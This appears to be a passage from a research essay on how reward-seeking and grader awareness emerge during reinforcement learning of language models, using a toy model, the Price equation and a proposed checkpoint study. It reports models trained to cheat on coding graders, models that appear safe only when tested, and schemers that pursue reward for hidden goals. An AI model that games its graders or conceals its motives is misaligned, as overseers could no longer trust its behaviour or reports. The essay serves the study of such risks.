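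The right kind of training evidently changes the gap. But the unmodified model already had a gap of 33 points, so a positive gap is less informative than a change between checkpoints. It's also unclear how far the cheating models had a single motive. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes training the same two base models to cheat in a wide range of coding environments, and concludes that they learned many cheating strategies and "some light drive" to use them. Højmark and colleagues probably tested these same trained models. If so, even a gap of 86 points need not mean that reward governs everything a model does.

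### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

The growth of reward-seeking in o3 could be an accident of one company's training or a general result of reinforcement learning on varied tasks. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, uses a small mathematical model to argue that the tendency is general. It treats reward-seeking as one of many patterns of thought that training can strengthen. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a definition of these patterns, which include shards: each is "a computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions" and that particular contexts may activate.

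In the toy model, every attempt at a task either involves thinking about the grader or does not. If the first happens with probability *p*, the expected reward in one environment is

*R* = *p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · *l*.

Here *s*, which the post calls the model's reward-seeking skill, is the average reward when the model thinks about the grader. The local skill *l* is the average reward when it doesn't, and comes from habits that work in that environment. Both skills can reach 1, so a model can earn full reward without representing reward.

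Each of the three quantities is a sigmoid of a hidden variable, which keeps it between 0 and 1. For example, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose training moves the hidden variables uphill on *R*, all at the same basic speed. Suppose also that there are *n* similar environments, that the habit of thinking about the grader carries over fully from each to all the others, and that the skills do not carry over at all. Then

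- the hidden variable behind *p* changes at the rate *n* · *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*)
- the hidden variable behind *s* changes at the rate *p* · *s*(1 − *s*)
- the hidden variable behind *l* changes at the rate (1 − *p*) · *l*(1 − *l*).

The habit grows as long as it leads to more reward than the local skill does, and each skill improves only when the model uses it.

A model might initially think about the grader in a fraction *p* = 1/1,000 of its attempts, earning *s* = 0.8 when it does and *l* = 0.2 when it doesn't. Local skill gets nearly all the practice, so *l* will eventually catch up with 0.8, and reward-seeking has to become common before then. While *p* is small, 1/*p* falls at a rate of about *n*(*s* − *l*). The lead *s* − *l* adds up to about 3.9 over the whole period, so 1/*p* falls by about 3.9*n* before local skill catches up.

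| Environments | 1/*p* at the start | 1/*p* when local skill catches up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 996 | Reward-seeking stays rare |
| 100 | 1,000 | 609 | Reward-seeking stays rare |
| 300 | 1,000 | (local skill never catches up) | Reward-seeking takes over |

The change happens at about 260 environments. Beyond that, reward-seeking becomes common while it still has a lead, and it then gets most of the practice. If reward-seeking had started at 1 in 10,000 attempts, it would have needed about 2,600 environments. The post's main result is that the number of environments needed and the starting probability fall on a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A similar pattern appeared in simulations of up to 10,000 environments that differed in their starting skills and in how much they resembled each other.

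Reward-seeking can also become the dominant goal without an early advantage if the model gets better at it quickly enough. For instance, a model that thinks about the grader might find better strategies sooner and reuse them in other tasks.

### What the toy model leaves out

The author calls the assumptions strong and unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help a model that is thinking about the grader. In practice it surely would, since a programmer who wants to please a reviewer still needs to know how to program. The author notes that including this effect would make reward-seeking more likely to win. A commenter counters that if reward-seeking relies on local skill in every environment, the extra reasoning about the grader may not be worthwhile, and further improving the local skill would be more effective.

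Another comment points out a more basic limit, which is that arithmetic also carries over between many environments but isn't reward-seeking. The model explains why varied training favors whatever carries over well, but reward-seeking has to compete with other things that do. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios led to improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training. A broad motive produced by varied training could therefore be beneficial.

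Experiments with language models support some parts of the toy model. *Select and Improve* (2026) separates two effects of reinforcement learning on reasoning: a model can learn which of its existing strategies to use on which problem, or it can get better at a strategy. These correspond roughly to *p* and the two skills. In one experiment, the choice of strategy had settled after about 40 training steps, while much of the improvement in performance came later. Selection also depended on the variety of strategies the model had before reinforcement learning started. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, similarly emphasizes that strategies common at the start gain most.

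If reward-seeking spreads like these strategies, it could become established well before a model's scores level off. Researchers who save checkpoints hundreds of steps apart might miss the change entirely.

### Measuring the pressure on a trait

Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since proposed a more general account. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The debate over why traits spread has relied mostly on qualitative arguments, and the researchers hope measurements will provide common ground for comparing and testing those arguments. They tested the framework on several models and training methods.

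An equation from evolutionary biology shows how such an accounting can work. George Price devised it to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Applied to a language model's answers, it is

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *t*) + E(*w* · Δ*t*).

Here *t* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, *w* is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability, and Δ*t* is any change in the answer's trait score. The first term is selection, in which answers with the trait become more common if they tend to earn more reward. The second is transmission, in which the same answer's trait score changes.

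*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to SAE features while a model trains on school mathematics problems. It follows one feature that initially correlated with higher reward, one that correlated with lower reward, and one that was neutral. Over 20 training steps, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction it moved. The equation is true by definition when *w* is measured exactly, so this result is informative because it links a correlation measured at the start to later changes. The features leveled off early, while the share of correct answers kept rising.

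A feature spreads by hitchhiking when it earns no reward itself but accompanies something that does. Grader awareness might have spread this way if, for example, the model paid closer attention to the whole prompt, which helped it solve more tasks and also detect more signs of a grader. Anthropic's steering result is evidence against pure hitchhiking, because the reward fell when the researchers suppressed the awareness.

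This experiment also shows how easily an internal measurement can become a behavioral one. The researchers kept each answer's trait score fixed during training, which removes the transmission term, so the average score could change only because the model wrote different answers. To learn whether the network itself has changed, researchers also need to show every checkpoint the same text.

### Different motives that fit training equally well

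Training rewards what a model does, so even a complete account of selection would not reveal the model's motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes three kinds of motivation that could each earn close to the maximum reward. A fitness-seeker wants whatever makes training keep its behavior, or something closely tied to that, such as reward. A schemer seeks the same thing as a means to a long-term goal of its own. A kludge is a collection of narrower motives that together produce the right behavior.

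The first two have a single goal that applies in every context, and the third is a network that has not consolidated. Redwood's post suggests training may favor the single goal, because a widely applicable pattern is reinforced in more circumstances. A schemer also needs a mechanism to check whether fitness still serves its long-term goal. The part that would abandon fitness is never used in training, so it might decay. These arguments concern which network is more likely to develop, but all three would earn about the same rewards.

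Reward-seekers are only one kind of fitness-seeker. Another kind cares about the return on its current action, which is the reward from that point on:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where γ discounts later rewards. If there is one reward at the end of an episode and no discounting, every action has the same return, and this model behaves exactly like one that wants reward for the episode as a whole. A third kind wants to keep its influence over how the AI behaves in deployment, and would give up reward to do so.

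The differences appear in unusual situations. Redwood's post describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated container. A model that wanted only reward for the current episode should set its reward to the maximum. A model that wanted to stay in use would decline, since developers might not deploy a model that took the offer. The reward-seeking model might also decline if it didn't believe the developers, and training against these tests could teach it not to believe them. Such training may remove visible reward-seeking but leave a motive that is harder to see.

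The grader gap can't distinguish all of these motives either. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Grader awareness is even weaker evidence of motive, because a rise in awareness is neither necessary nor sufficient for reward-seeking. A model may think about its grader and then ignore it, or act against it, because of its other values. A model may also act on its beliefs about graders without thinking about them, as a driver who has learned where the speed cameras are may slow down out of habit.

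### Measuring both on the same checkpoints

Anthropic has published the trend in grader awareness for one of its models, and OpenAI has published the trend in the grader gap for one of its own. Because the trends come from different models, they don't show whether the internal sign comes first. To find out, researchers would have to measure both on the same checkpoints of one training run.

The internal measurement should use a fixed set of transcripts as well as new ones from each checkpoint. If measured awareness rose only in the new transcripts, the model might just be writing in a way that the tools associate with graders. The fixed set should include transcripts from low-risk environments and real use, since awareness would have to spread beyond the high-risk environments to suggest that one motive is taking over.

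For the behavioral measurement, researchers would make pairs of copies of each checkpoint, teach the two copies in each pair opposite beliefs, and record when the grader gap crossed a threshold set in advance. A rise in ordinary test scores could not serve as the behavioral event. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models can learn shortcuts, such as appearing safe only in test-like situations, while their normal performance score stays the same or improves.

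Steering could test whether grader awareness contributes to the gap between the two copies. At each checkpoint, the researchers could suppress grader awareness in both copies and measure the gap again. If the gap shrank for both coding style and honesty, the same representation would be helping to produce reward-seeking in both areas. If it shrank only for style, grader awareness would be one influence among several, as it seems to have been in Anthropic's model. If it did not shrink at all, the model's response to beliefs about graders might be habitual, and grader awareness would be a poor warning sign even if it had appeared before the gap.

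The design also needs training runs in which reward-seeking never develops. Based on the toy model, training on few environments or starting from a model that almost never thinks about graders might produce such runs. If awareness rose just as much in them, the rise would be a false alarm, and would probably mean that the model had learned to recognize training.

The two measures should also be compared because they need different amounts of compute. Testing three features against three opposing authorities takes 18 retrained copies of every checkpoint. Probes need far less compute, and Anthropic already ran them on every transcript during most of Mythos 5's training after the initial stage, without using the scores as a training signal. As with Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitor, the reduced compute could justify using probes even if they give no earlier warning.
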